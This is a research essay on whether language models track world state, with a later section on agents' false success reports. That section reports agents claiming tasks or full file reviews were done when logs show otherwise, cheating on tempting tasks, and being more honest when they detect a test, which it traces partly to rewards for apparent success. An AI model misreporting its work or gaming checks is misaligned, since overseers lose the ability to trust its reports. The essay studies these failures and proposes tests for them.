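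The models were good at their task. The shortest-path model found the true shortest route for 97% of new pairs of intersections. The table compares the three new scores with two common tests, one of legal next turns and one that uses a linear probe for the taxi's location.

| Training routes | Legal next turns | Location probe | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
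|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest paths with traffic | 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The 100% figures are rounded, and no model was perfect. A probe could usually recover the taxi's location from a model's activations, even in models that treated two routes to that location differently. In a test of just the next turn, the random-walk model's compression score was 1.00 instead of 0.50, so its inconsistencies appeared only further along the route.

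Compression is a strict test, because a pair of routes fails if a single turn in any of the 30 continuations falls below the threshold. If each continuation had 50 turns, each pair would be tested on 1,500 turns. A model that was consistent on 99.95% of those turns, with errors scattered at random, would still score only about 0.47. So the random-walk model's score of 0.50 doesn't mean that it loses its place half the time.

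The training data also partly explains the shortest-path models' low recall. Many legal turns lead away from the destination, and a model that had learned the data perfectly would reject them. This doesn't explain their poor compression score, however, because the shortest remaining route depends only on the taxi's location and destination.

Vafa and colleagues then tried to draw the map that the random-walk model's routes implied. They used 6,400 routes between random intersections, about a fifth of them invalid. Their algorithm kept the real intersections and used real streets wherever it could. When a route took a turn that doesn't exist, the algorithm added a street up to half a mile long, choosing the one that allowed the largest number of the following turns. The resulting map had streets with impossible directions, such as one labelled northwest that ran east, and others that would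 need flyovers.

A model that had learned the map but occasionally gave a wrong direction would also produce some false streets. To check this, the researchers took correct routes, changed a turn in about a fifth of them and redrew the map. The result was much closer to the real Manhattan than the map drawn from the model's routes. The false streets are the algorithm's guesses and needn't correspond to anything in the model, but the comparison is good evidence that the model's errors aren't just occasional slips.

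### Detours

The researchers also tested whether inconsistency matters in practice. At each step, with a fixed probability, they replaced the model's turn with another legal turn from which it could still reach the destination. The table shows how often the model produced a valid route.

| Training routes | No detours | 1% of steps | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
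| Shortest paths with traffic | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

In the 1% column, the model completed 69% of its routes. The shortest-path training routes average about 38 turns, and a route of that length has a 68% chance of meeting no detour, so a single detour was apparently almost always enough to make the model fail. After a detour, the taxi is still at an ordinary intersection and heading for an ordinary destination, so a model that worked from the taxi's location would have had little trouble. Only the history is unusual, because no shortest path contains a detour.

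Vafa and colleagues point out that the model with the best compression and distinction scores also handled detours best. This is only weak evidence for the metrics, because there were only three models and the random-walk model was trained on wandering routes throughout.

### How improbable is impossible?

A language model gives almost every token at least a tiny probability, so the experimenter has to choose a threshold below which a continuation counts as rejected. Any such threshold could be called arbitrary. Vafa and colleagues repeated the taxi tests with several thresholds, using smaller samples, and found that the results depended a good deal on the choice.

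| Threshold | Shortest paths: compression | Shortest paths: recall | Random walks: compression | Random walks: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 1.00 |
| 1% | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.46 | 1.00 |
| 0.01% | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.79 | 0.97 |
| 0.0001% | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.99 | 0.11 |

A lower threshold lets the model accept more continuations after every history, which improves compression but eventually erases real distinctions. The researchers conclude that every model's map is incoherent whatever the threshold. This seems right for the shortest-path model, whose recall never exceeds 0.29. The evidence against the random-walk model is weaker, because it scores 0.79 on compression and 0.97 on recall at a threshold of 0.01%. It also has the best compression score at every threshold, so the metrics are better for comparing models than for measuring how much of the map any one model has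 learned.

### Othello and seating puzzles

Each rule that researchers found in Othello-GPT applies to only a few squares, which raised the question of whether the network treats a board the same way when different move orders lead to it. According to Vafa and colleagues, it nearly always does. They tested two versions of the network, one trained on random legal games, whose encoded board researchers had edited, and one trained on championship games. Probes and ordinary tests of legal moves had shown little difference between the two.

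| Training games | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Valid games with 10% random detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random legal games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 97% |
| Championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 | 5% |

Editing and route-testing therefore agree about the first network. A board assembled from local rules can be consistent enough to pass a severe test.

The championship network's compression score of zero may partly reflect what it learned about players. The order in which experts reach a position could reveal their plans, and a good model of real games would then predict different moves after different orders. But this can't explain why the network made illegal moves after a few detours. As with the taxi networks, the network trained on more varied histories learned more about the state.

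The third test used language models. Three people sit in three seats, and a series of statements narrows down who sits where. The state is the set of arrangements that are still possible, so different lists of statements can lead to the same state. The researchers gave a model two lists that led to the same state and asked after each whether a further statement was possible.

GPT-4 solved every puzzle in which the statements fixed the whole arrangement, but its compression precision was only 0.21. The best of the eight models, Qwen 1.5 with 110 billion parameters, scored 0.53. Distinction recall ranged from 0.18 to 0.57. A pair of lists failed if the model's answers differed for any of five further statements. If errors were independent, GPT-4's score would mean it gave matching answers about 73% of the time, which is still poor for a puzzle with only six arrangements. These models are more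 than two years old, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones.

### Orbits without Newton's law

In a follow-up, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, applied the same two requirements to how a model learns something new. For an environment with a finite number of states, their method is:

1. Give every state a random label, 0 or 1.
2. Train a copy of the model to predict the labels from 100 example histories.
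3. Record its predictions for histories it hasn't seen.
4. Repeat with 100 different sets of labels.

If a model relies on the state, it should make the same predictions after two histories that lead to the same state, and often different predictions after histories that lead to different states. The researchers score models on each requirement from 0, for an uninformative model, to 1.

A transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70 for treating the same board alike and 0.62 for telling boards apart. An untrained network of the same design scored 0.71 and 0.84. By this measure, learning Othello had not made the network any more likely to rely on the board, but it did make facts about the board much easier to learn. When both networks were trained to predict which colour had more discs, the one that had learned Othello reached 96% accuracy and the other 75%. The network evidently had useful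 information about the board, but the order of the moves still influenced what it learned from a few examples.

Part of the explanation is that the network tended to group boards with the same legal next moves. Its score for telling boards apart was 0.46 when the legal moves were the same and 0.63 when they differed. This fits the earlier finding that models keep what their task requires and little else. It may also explain why Othello-GPT did so well in the 2024 study, which tested a network only on the moves it had learned to predict.

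In the study's best-known experiment, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, each described as a list of positions over time. The model's predictions for new systems accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position. That figure slightly overstates the model's skill, because planets move slowly between observations, and repeating a planet's last position would account for about 99.8% of the variation around its average. Still, the model's mean squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that method's.

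They then asked whether the model had learned Newton's law of gravitation, which gives the force between a planet and its sun as

F = G·m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. After further training on a small sample of true forces from our own solar system, the model predicted the remaining forces poorly. In a larger experiment, the researchers trained it on forces from thousands of systems and used a program to search for the formula that best fitted its predictions. The program found a different formula for each of five samples, including one in which the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19·m₁)). When they replaced the model with a simple method that had access to the true masses and positions, the same program found Newton's law every time.

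A planet's path around a much heavier sun barely depends on the planet's own mass, so the force can't be worked out from the path alone. In the larger experiment, the researchers therefore included two true forces from each test orbit in the training data, which left only the distance to account for. The simple method still has an advantage in the comparison because it had the masses.

They conclude that the transformer behaves as if it had a different law for each sample. The poor predictions are good evidence that the transformer didn't use Newton's law, but the strange formulas add little to that evidence, because a program that searches for a formula will find one for any set of numbers. If the predictions are mostly error, the program will find a different formula for each sample.

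Failing to find Newton's law also doesn't show that the model had no world model. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) trained transformers on a simplified version of the task and found that they predicted orbits by fitting ellipses, as the astronomer Johannes Kepler did. When the models could see only the last two positions, they learned Newton's method instead. Two positions are enough to work out a planet's velocity, but not to fit an ellipse to its path. Kepler's model doesn't include forces, but it predicts positions well and is easy to use with a long record of past positions.

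This illustrates a general limitation of these tests: someone has to specify the states in advance. The 2024 metrics need a known automaton. The 2025 method also works with continuous quantities such as distance, but it still compares the model with one proposed description of the world. A low score means the model doesn't follow that description, but it may follow another.

In a small additional test, Vafa and colleagues gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a planet's positions at 450 times and ten force values labelled only as "outcomes". Most of the models' predictions of the force at the other times were poor. Their training data surely covered Newton's law, so the difficulty may have been recognising that it applied.

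### Predicting what the environment will do

When an environment is software, an experimenter can run it instead of writing out its automaton. This allows another kind of test, in which a model simulates the environment by predicting the result of each action. Developers are interested in such models because they could use them to train agents when the real environment is slow or expensive.

*From Word to World* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this in several text environments. It compared prompted models with Qwen2.5-7B trained on tens of thousands of recorded interactions from each environment. The table shows how often each model predicted the next observation exactly.

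| Environment | Claude Sonnet 4.5, three examples | Qwen2.5-7B, trained |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 77.0% | 99.9% |
| SciWorld (science experiments) | 73.1% | 98.6% |
| TextWorld (text adventures) | 49.1% | 70.6% |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 56.7% | 79.1% |

The TextWorld scores are probably too low, since different wordings can describe the same state.

At 79% accuracy per step, a run of ten steps in WebShop has only a 10% chance of containing no error. To see whether such errors matter, Li and colleagues let an agent attempt tasks inside the simulation and then repeated its actions in the real environment. Their consistency ratio is

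consistency ratio = success rate of the repeated actions ÷ success rate of the agent in the real environment.

With the trained Qwen model as the simulator, the ratio averaged 0.96 in ALFWorld, 0.91 in SciWorld, 0.92 in TextWorld and 0.67 in WebShop. Many of the errors in WebShop must therefore have been harmless to the task. The simulator's main difficulty there was inventing realistic search results. When the researchers started the simulation with real search results, the ratio for GPT-4o as the agent rose from 0.56 to nearly 1.

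The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) incorrectly describes this ratio as the share of simulated successes that also succeed in reality, which would be a better measure. In one WebShop test, with GPT-4-turbo as the agent and a trained Llama model as the simulator, the ratio was 1.01, even though the simulator reported success in 25% of runs and the same actions succeeded in only 18% when repeated in the real environment.

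### One step with the state supplied

In a long run, a model may make a wrong prediction because it has lost track of the state or because it misjudges how an action changes the state. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) isolated the second problem by giving models the complete current state, the action and the code that carries it out. The models had to predict the message the software would return and every change to the stored data. The table gives the range across seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with 100 examples in each row.

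| Items of data changed | Correct new state | Correct message |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98–100% | 57–69% |
| 1 | 53–81% | 27–95% |
| 2 | 22–39% | 33–93% |
| 5 | 1–6% | 27–87% |
| 7 | 6–24% | 11–89% |

The trivial cases again account for much of the overall score. On the original set of 400 examples, the models got 33–42% of the new states right, but a program that always predicted no change would have got 25%.

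Difficulty depends on more than the number of changes. If a model got each item right 70% of the time, independently, it would get all five right 17% of the time, well above the actual scores. Some examples are impossible to answer exactly because they include a value such as the time at which the software ran. About a quarter of the failures with three or more changes involved such a value. In one case, Qwen3.5 identified all five changes but got the time wrong by 34 seconds. Some large changes are easy because they repeat a pattern, such as blocking ten consecutive dates in a calendar, which helps to explain why scores rise again at seven changes.

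Other errors were real failures to use the state. DeepSeek-V3.2 predicted that the software would refuse to complete a task because it was "already completed", although the data in the prompt listed the task as in progress. Letting the models reason first raised their accuracy on examples with changes only slightly, from 10–23% to 19–25%.

The predicted message is often right when the predicted state is wrong, which is the most troubling result for anyone training agents this way. With five changes in the original set, GLM-5 predicted the right message 90% of the time and the right state 2% of the time. An agent that sees only the messages would have no sign that the simulated state was wrong.

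### Long histories and current models

A test that supplies the state at every step doesn't check whether a model can keep track of it. *Masked Diffusion Language Models are Strong and Steerable Text-Based World Models* (2026) measured how simulations drift when nobody corrects them. For ordinary language models, the share of steps that passed a check of the state fell from 96.1% in the first five steps to 89.4% after step 25. For models that fill in text in any order instead of writing it from left to right, it fell from 96.8% to 91.7%. *Long-Horizon Textual World Modeling through Structured Reasoning* (2026) proposes training a model to reason through a whole series of actions and write down only what changes at each step, with a reward for each intermediate state that helps predict later ones.

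A model that gets each step right may still fail when many events interact. *World Agent* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) made eight models responsible for keeping a simulated world running. Every model did worst at checking which events caused which, and scores fell as the researchers removed structure they had built into the world beforehand.

*Grid-Bench* (2026) helps answer the objection that these studies use old language models. It gives six models a grid and a series of events, and asks for the complete final grid. GPT-5.6 Sol was right 95% of the time after one event and 13% after 64. Small errors could again explain the fall, since a model that handled each event correctly 97% of the time would get about 14% of grids right after 64 events.

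Every model in *Grid-Bench* sometimes gave a wrong grid partway through a history and a correct one later in the same history. The benchmark tests each point separately, so a model doesn't have to build on its earlier answer, and a later event can overwrite a square that the model had got wrong. But asking for the grid doesn't test whether a model treats two routes to the same grid alike. An experimenter could test this with pairs of histories that end in the same grid, checking whether the model predicts the same effects from further events for both. *Tracking World States with Language Models* (2025) suggests a way to score the answers in chess, by comparing the sequences of moves that are legal from the model's board with those that are legal from the true board. A misplaced piece then counts as a larger error if it changes which moves are possible afterward.

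## Checking an acting model's reports against the record

An agent is a model that carries out tasks with software tools. Its final message usually describes a state it was supposed to bring about, such as a cancelled booking or a repaired program, so a false message can come from acting badly, describing badly, or both. The request itself also makes a report of success more likely. After a customer asks for a refund and the agent tries to issue one, "your refund has been processed" is a likely closing line whether or not the money moved.

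An acting model's reports are easier to check than descriptions of pictures, because a database holds the final state and a log holds every command and reply. A false success is a report that a task is done when the environment's state shows that it isn't.

### Three standards for a report

Suppose someone tells an agent to shut a door and check that the window is locked. The agent sends a command to shut the door, and a sensor reads "shut". Then the latch slips and the door swings open. The agent never checks the window, which happens to be locked. The agent reports, "The door is shut. I checked the window, and it is locked."

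| Part of the report | Final state | What the agent observed | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The door is shut" | False | Supported | No claim |
| "The window is locked" | True | Unsupported | No claim |
| "I checked the window" | No claim | No claim | False |

Customers mostly care about the final state. But an agent can be wrong about the final state through no fault in its reporting, or right about it by luck, so comparing the report with the agent's observations is a fairer test of whether its words depend on what it could know. Comparing the report with the agent's actions requires only the log, so it works even when nobody knows the right outcome of the task.

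### The final state

In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) compared agents' closing messages with the final state in 9,876 customer-service runs from tau2-bench. In this public benchmark, an agent talks to a simulated customer and changes records with software tools. A run succeeds if the records end up as the task requires. Agents built on eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, failed 1,730 times.

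A program sorted these failures by looking for phrases in the last message. It treated phrases such as "successfully", "has been cancelled" and "all set" as claims of completion, and phrases such as "I cannot" and "transferred to a human" as admissions. It labelled a message with a claim and no admission a false success, one with an admission and no claim an honest failure, and the rest ambiguous.

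| Domain | Runs | Failures | False success | Honest failure | Ambiguous | False successes as a share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% | 10% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% | 10% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% | 0.4% |

The three middle percentages are shares of the failures. False success ranged from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview. The Qwen model's written reasoning tended to contain arguments that an action should have worked, rather than checks of whether it had.

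Hand-made labels for 200 of the failures matched the program's in 91.5% of cases. Even so, a claim of completion can be true when the task has failed. An agent that granted a refund against company policy would fail the task, but its statement that it had processed the refund would be true. The same goes for an agent that changed the right flight but charged the wrong card, if it mentioned only the flight. The program would label both as false successes, so some of the 45–47% may be true reports from failed tasks.

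Advani's other set of runs doesn't rely on phrases. In AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated email, payment and shopping apps, an agent ends by writing "success" or "fail" in a status field, and automatic tests check the apps' data. In 1,425 of the 1,879 failed runs with an explicit status (75.8%), the agent had written "success". This rate doesn't cover all failures, because Advani left out runs that ended without a status and two agent designs that wrote "success" whenever they finished. The models were old, with GPT-4o among the newest.

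The 3% in telecom may point to a way to prevent false success. The simulated customer there can check the state independently, so an agent that wrongly announced a repair might hear that the phone still didn't work. Ambiguous messages can't explain the contrast with the other domains, because the telecom share would reach only 21% even if all of its ambiguous messages were false successes. But the domains also differ in their tasks, and telecom, with 15 false successes, is the only one in the study where the customer can check the state. Advani offers the effect of checking as a hypothesis. A controlled comparison would run the same telecom tasks once with a customer who can check the phone and once with a customer who can't.

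### Why model judges missed it

Developers often ask another language model to read a transcript and judge whether the agent succeeded. Advani tried five judges with five prompts each, and measured how well their suspicion scores separated false successes from real ones. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen false success gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing scores 0.5, and the best result was 0.64. Adding the full task specification didn't help.

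Advani's explanation is that the judges took confident closing language as evidence of completion. Asked how likely a task was to be finished, on a scale from 0 to 1, they gave ratings 0.27 to 0.36 higher when the closing message claimed success than when it admitted failure. This preference is reasonable in itself, because an admission is good evidence of failure. But it can't separate real successes from false ones, which end in the same way and can be told apart only by the tool calls and replies. The closing message can't be the whole problem, since removing it raised the best judge's score only from 0.58 to 0.64. The judges evidently also failed to work out the final state from the tool calls.

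The app runs give weaker evidence against judges than Advani suggests. The judges had to say whether the agent had completed its task, and their best AUROC was 0.54. But that score measured how well they separated false successes from honest failures. The agent had completed none of those tasks, so a perfect judge would have given the same answer every time and scored 0.5.

A simple classifier trained on word frequencies did much better on the customer-service runs, with an AUROC of about 0.83 on new tasks. When it flagged the most suspicious tenth of runs, it caught 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge, though half of its flags were false alarms. The classifier learns what failing runs tend to look like and doesn't check the state. Its AUROC fell to 0.67 when it was trained on airline runs and tested on retail ones, or the reverse.

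### Reaching a goal and reporting it

A report of success can be uninformative even when it is usually right. In *From Language to Action* (Shaji, Huppertz et al., 2026), language models controlled a simulated robot that tidied a house. DeepSeek V3.1 swapped a mug and a cube correctly in 75.5% of 306 attempts but reported success in all 306. Like the model that calls every door open, it gave the same report every time, so its reports carried no information about whether a swap had worked. False reports could also affect later tasks, because the robot stored each report in a memory that it searched before those tasks.

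Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Done, But Not Sure*, separated the acting from the reporting. They put 20 models through 1,000 episodes in simulated houses, with tasks such as turning on a lamp, finding an object or moving something out of the way. At each step a model saw one first-person image. Nothing told it whether its last action had worked. It had to end the episode with a report, such as "success", "fail", "on" or "closed", before it ran out of steps. Each episode then got two scores:

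W = 1 if the goal holds at the end, and 0 otherwise;

B = 1 if W = 1 and the agent has issued a report that matches the state, and 0 otherwise.

The table gives the averages for five of the models and the most informative failure for each. A report is false if it contradicts the environment's state, and missing if the model used up its steps without reporting.

| Model | Goal reached (W) | Reached and correctly reported (B) | B ÷ W | False or missing reports, share of all episodes |
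|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.7% | 56.4% | 98% | 24.6% false |
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 40.4% | 37.1% | 92% | 37.2% false |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 39.9% | 17.4% | 44% | 66.1% missing |
| GPT-5.4 | 29.2% | 24.7% | 85% | 54.0% false |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 25.2% | 21.1% | 84% | 69.9% false |

Doubao and InternVL reached the goal about equally often, but Doubao reported it more than twice as often. InternVL reached the goal in 399 episodes but made no report in 201 of them, mostly because it kept walking around. The gap between W and B isn't enough to judge a model's reports, because it covers only episodes where the model reached the goal. Claude Sonnet 4 has a small gap of 4.1 points, but the published rates imply that at least 88% of the episodes in which it missed the goal ended in a false report.

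In 65–88% of false reports of success, depending on the model, the agent had neither moved closer to its target nor changed anything relevant. Chen and colleagues say that the model may have misjudged the state or may use the report as a default way to exit, and that their test doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

In one experiment, the models were told after each action whether an object was too far away to reach and whether something had blocked the path, but not whether the task was complete. Gemini's share of goals reached rose by 13.9 points, and its correct reports rose by almost as much. Claude Sonnet 4's false reports fell by 23 points, so it had probably made many of them because it didn't know that an action had failed. Its correct reports rose by only 0.9 points, because with this feedback it often reached the step limit without reporting. InternVL ran into far fewer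 obstacles but still omitted its reports about as often as before.

### What the agent observed

A robot that sees one image at a time can misreport a lamp because it never saw the lamp clearly. To compare words with observations, an experimenter has to control what the model sees and know what follows from it. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026) built three kinds of world for this purpose in *HalluWorld*. Each comes with a full record of its state, a rule for which part the model sees, and a rule for which source to trust when two conflict. A claim counts as a hallucination if it is false according to that record. When the model hasn't seen enough to know, the right answer is "can't determine", even if a guess would have been correct.

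The grid world has rooms with doors, fires and floods, and comes with 839 questions. The chess world shows positions from real puzzles after 14 further random moves, with 350 questions. The terminal world uses logs of up to 60,000 characters from an agent doing software tasks on a Linux computer, with 529 questions. The table shows how often some of the models answered wrongly.

| Model | Grid | Chess | Terminal |
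|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, with reasoning | 5.0% | 0.3% | 5.9% |
| o3 | 6.8% | 2.0% | 10.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, with reasoning | 6.4% | 24.7% | 15.7% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 9.3% | 44.5% | 56.5% |
| GPT-4o | 12.6% | 62.9% | 38.4% |

Models with reasoning could use up to 16,000 tokens to think, while the others had to answer within 256. Liu and colleagues warn that this partly explains the difference between the two groups in the terminal world. More reasoning didn't always help. In the grid world, it raised Claude Opus 4.6's error rate on questions about causes from 20.1% to 25.2%.

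The five types of question produced very different results, even for the best model.

| Type | What the question requires | GPT-5.5, grid | GPT-5.5, terminal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptual | Reading a fact from the current view | 0.4% | 0.9% |
| Memory | Following a fact across earlier views | 5.9% | 2.8% |
| Causal | Working out causes or effects | 25.3% | 0.9% |
| Uncertainty | Noticing that the evidence is insufficient | 0.1% | 23.1% |
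| Compound | Combining several pieces of evidence | 2.7% | 1.9% |

The causal questions differ between the worlds, which probably explains much of the contrast in that row. In the grid, a model may have to predict which squares will still be passable after a flood, while in the terminal it looks for the cause of something that has already happened.

The uncertainty row matters most for agents' reports. GPT-5.5 nearly always recognised missing evidence in the small, tidy grid, but it got about a quarter of the terminal questions wrong when the evidence didn't settle the answer. Some of these errors may come from wrong labels, because GPT-5.4 both wrote the terminal questions and rated whether the evidence settled them, and no person checked its ratings. A model could therefore lose a point for a sound inference.

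Models also gave written statements too much weight relative to what they could see. When a signpost contradicted the scene, even strong models partly followed the signpost, although they should have trusted the scene. An agent faces a similar conflict when it reads "refund submitted" in a tool's reply and then sees an unchanged balance. Even an accurate notice could increase errors. On one causal puzzle, Claude Opus 4.6 answered 28.4% of questions incorrectly without a notice board and 42.0% incorrectly with a correct one.

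Most of these questions are about someone else's actions. In another test, models answered while navigating the grid themselves, and Liu and colleagues compared these answers with those the models gave after reading the same route. Acting often reduced errors for models with reasoning, by up to 13.2 points, but could increase them when the model had to remember a long history.

### What the agent did

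A direct question tells the model which fact to look for, but an agent that writes its own report has to notice what it left out. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, tested whether agents do this with OverclaimBench, a set of five tasks in which an agent reviews a collection of files. The tasks were a sprint plan for a software team, a check of mathematical proofs, a security audit, a review of server configurations and a decision on whether to release a payment service. All the files fitted within each model's context window, the amount of text it can process at once. The prompts asked each agent to explain the scope of its review.

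A file counted as read if a tool's output included at least one line that appeared in no other file. This is very lenient, since a search that displays one such line from a thousand-line file is enough. Reading by subagents, which the main agent can call on for help, also counted. Even so, agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs, and they displayed all of the files' unique lines in only 19.3%.

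Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, then compared each report with the list of unread files. When a review was incomplete, the report counted as an admission if the agent disclosed the gap, an overclaim if it falsely claimed to have read the files in full, and an omission if it did neither. Smyth and colleagues call overclaims and omissions misleading. The table gives results for eight of the twelve models. Each had 100 runs except Gemini, which had 40 because it refused three of the tasks.

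| Model | All files read | Admission | Omission | Overclaim | Misleading, share of incomplete reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 13% | 1% | 39% | 75% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 25% | 0% | 36% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25% | 13% | 14% | 48% | 83% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41% | 3% | 22% | 34% | 95% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 22% | 3% | 31% | 44% | 96% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18% | 20% | 54% | 8% | 76% |
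| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 15% | 30% | 55% | 85% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 43% | 10% | 5% | 42% | 82% |
| All twelve | 32.1% | 13.3% | 18.7% | 35.9% | 80.4% |

The 80.4% combines two faults. In 52.8% of incomplete reviews the report claimed more reading than the log showed, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the gap. The definition of reading is stricter on these omissions than it looks. If an agent searched every file for passwords, a file with no matches would count as unread even though the search had covered it, because none of its text was displayed. Overclaims are safer evidence because they require an explicit claim to have read files in full.

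To see whether the gaps mattered, Smyth and colleagues had planted one to four defects in each collection. Agents that overclaimed missed 58.2% of the defects, while those that had read something from every file missed 32.4%, a ratio of about 1.8. The false claim hides the misses from the user but doesn't cause them. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more, 76.8%, and across all runs agents reported 83.2% of the defects when they had seen all the relevant lines but only 1.8% when they hadn't. An agent can also overclaim and still find every defect, so its conclusions about the files are right but its account of its own work is false.

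Requiring agents to use subagents increased the share of runs that covered every file. But among the reviews that were still incomplete, misleading reports became more common for the Claude models and stayed near 100% for the GPT models. The rates also depend on the tasks. Smyth and colleagues made the collections large and spread the evidence across files partly because simpler collections didn't reliably produce overclaiming, so the rate of four misleading reports in every five incomplete jobs may not hold for other kinds of work.

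### Rates that developers publish

AI companies release a system card with each major model, describing how the model did in their own tests. Smyth and colleagues report that Anthropic's cards for the Claude 5 models include scores for "false completion claims", and that Anthropic acknowledges in the Claude Opus 5 card that the model can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them. Citing the card for Claude Fable 5, the marketing blog Digital Applied (2026) reports that the model was dishonest in 4.6% of its summaries of code, compared with 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. On OverclaimBench, however, Fable 5 falsely claimed a full review in 39 of 100 runs. A model may accurately describe code it has just written but overstate how much of a large collection it has read, so a low rate on one test shouldn't reassure anyone about the other.

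Anthropic gives no rate for some other findings in the cards. It reports "a surprising number of cases" in which Claude Opus 5 confidently gave an answer it was unsure about. It also describes Claude Mythos 5.1 as less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, because Mythos 5.1 more often follows instructions to assert things it knows to be false.

The blogger peralice (2026), who is outside the company, describes tentative tests of Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*. The model cheated far less than earlier ones on most tasks. In some of the runs where it did cheat, the numbers in its description of the solution differed from those in its code, and the differences changed what the solution did. Those reports failed the test of what the agent did, but they were convincing enough that peralice at first thought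 the automatic grader was wrong.

The same post reports that Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs on one task designed to tempt it, but in only 7% when the prompt began by saying that the environment measured agents' behaviour. For Fable 5.1, the extra line made little difference (57% and 53%). *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), a blog post by cheema, cites the system card for Mythos 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2. The card reports signs in 43% of audit transcripts that the model treated the situation as a test and let this affect a choice. If models are more honest when they think someone is testing them, dishonesty rates measured in obvious tests may be lower than those in ordinary work.

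### Lost track, habit or reward

An agent might falsely report success because it has lost track of the state. This fits the household robots, which got no confirmation of their actions and reported more accurately when given it. It fits OverclaimBench less well, since the agent had access to the log of opened files, and strong models make few errors when asked about facts in a long log. But to find the unread files, an agent has to compare everything it opened with everything it was supposed to open, which is harder than looking up one fact.

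Models may also claim success out of habit. Finished tasks usually end with a message saying they are finished, and a model may write that message when it reaches the end of its work, much as models describe images they never received. DeepSeek's unbroken run of reported successes looks like an example of this habit, as do the reports from robots that had made no progress. In OverclaimBench, agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as those that had read nearly all of it. Habit can't fully explain those results, because agents admitted in about a fifth of incomplete reviews that they hadn't read everything.

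Smyth and colleagues favour training as the explanation. If an agent's grader sees only a convincing summary, claiming to have finished can earn the same reward as finishing, and admitting a gap may earn less. They cite OpenAI, which traced its o3 model's false claims about its own actions to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI has since tried to reduce such claims by training models on impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure, but the later GPT-5.6 models were still misleading in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews. Smyth and colleagues also describe how the problem could arise even if no false report earned a reward. If the training tasks were easy enough that the agent always did the work, training would never have distinguished doing the work from claiming to have done it, and the difference would appear only on longer tasks.

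These explanations overlap, since rewards could produce the habit. But they make different predictions, and the methods used on doors and game boards can test some of them.

One test is to stop an agent just before its final report, make a second copy, and ask the first which files it hasn't opened. The second copy writes the report without being asked this, because the question may prompt the agent to check. If the first copy answers correctly but the report is wrong about those files, that would show that the agent could still recover the state and that the fault lay in what it reported.

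A counterfactual test would change one line of the log at the same point, for example from "refund issued" to "card declined", and make an equally long but irrelevant change in another copy. An agent that writes its closing report out of habit should write the same report in every case. If the report changes to match the edited line, the agent reads its log, and its false reports must come from cases where the log is harder to interpret or where the agent misreports what it has read.

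Probes could help with that last distinction. If a probe trained on finished and unfinished tasks classifies a task as unfinished from the model's activations while the agent writes "done", the model encodes the state and misreports it, as did the model that researchers instructed to give the opposite answer. The runs used to train the probe would need to include unfinished tasks with confident reports and finished tasks with hesitant ones. Otherwise the probe might learn to predict the agent's tone rather than the task's state.

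Comparing a model's reports with the record can show that it overclaims, but finding out why takes an experiment on training. Researchers could train two copies of a model on the same long tasks, with a grader that sees only the final report for one copy and the whole log for the other. If only the first copy learned to overclaim, rewards for apparent success would be enough to cause it. A third copy could train on tasks so easy that it always finished them, so it would never be rewarded for a false report. If it still overclaimed on longer tasks afterward, the better explanation would be one that doesn't depend on rewarding false reports.
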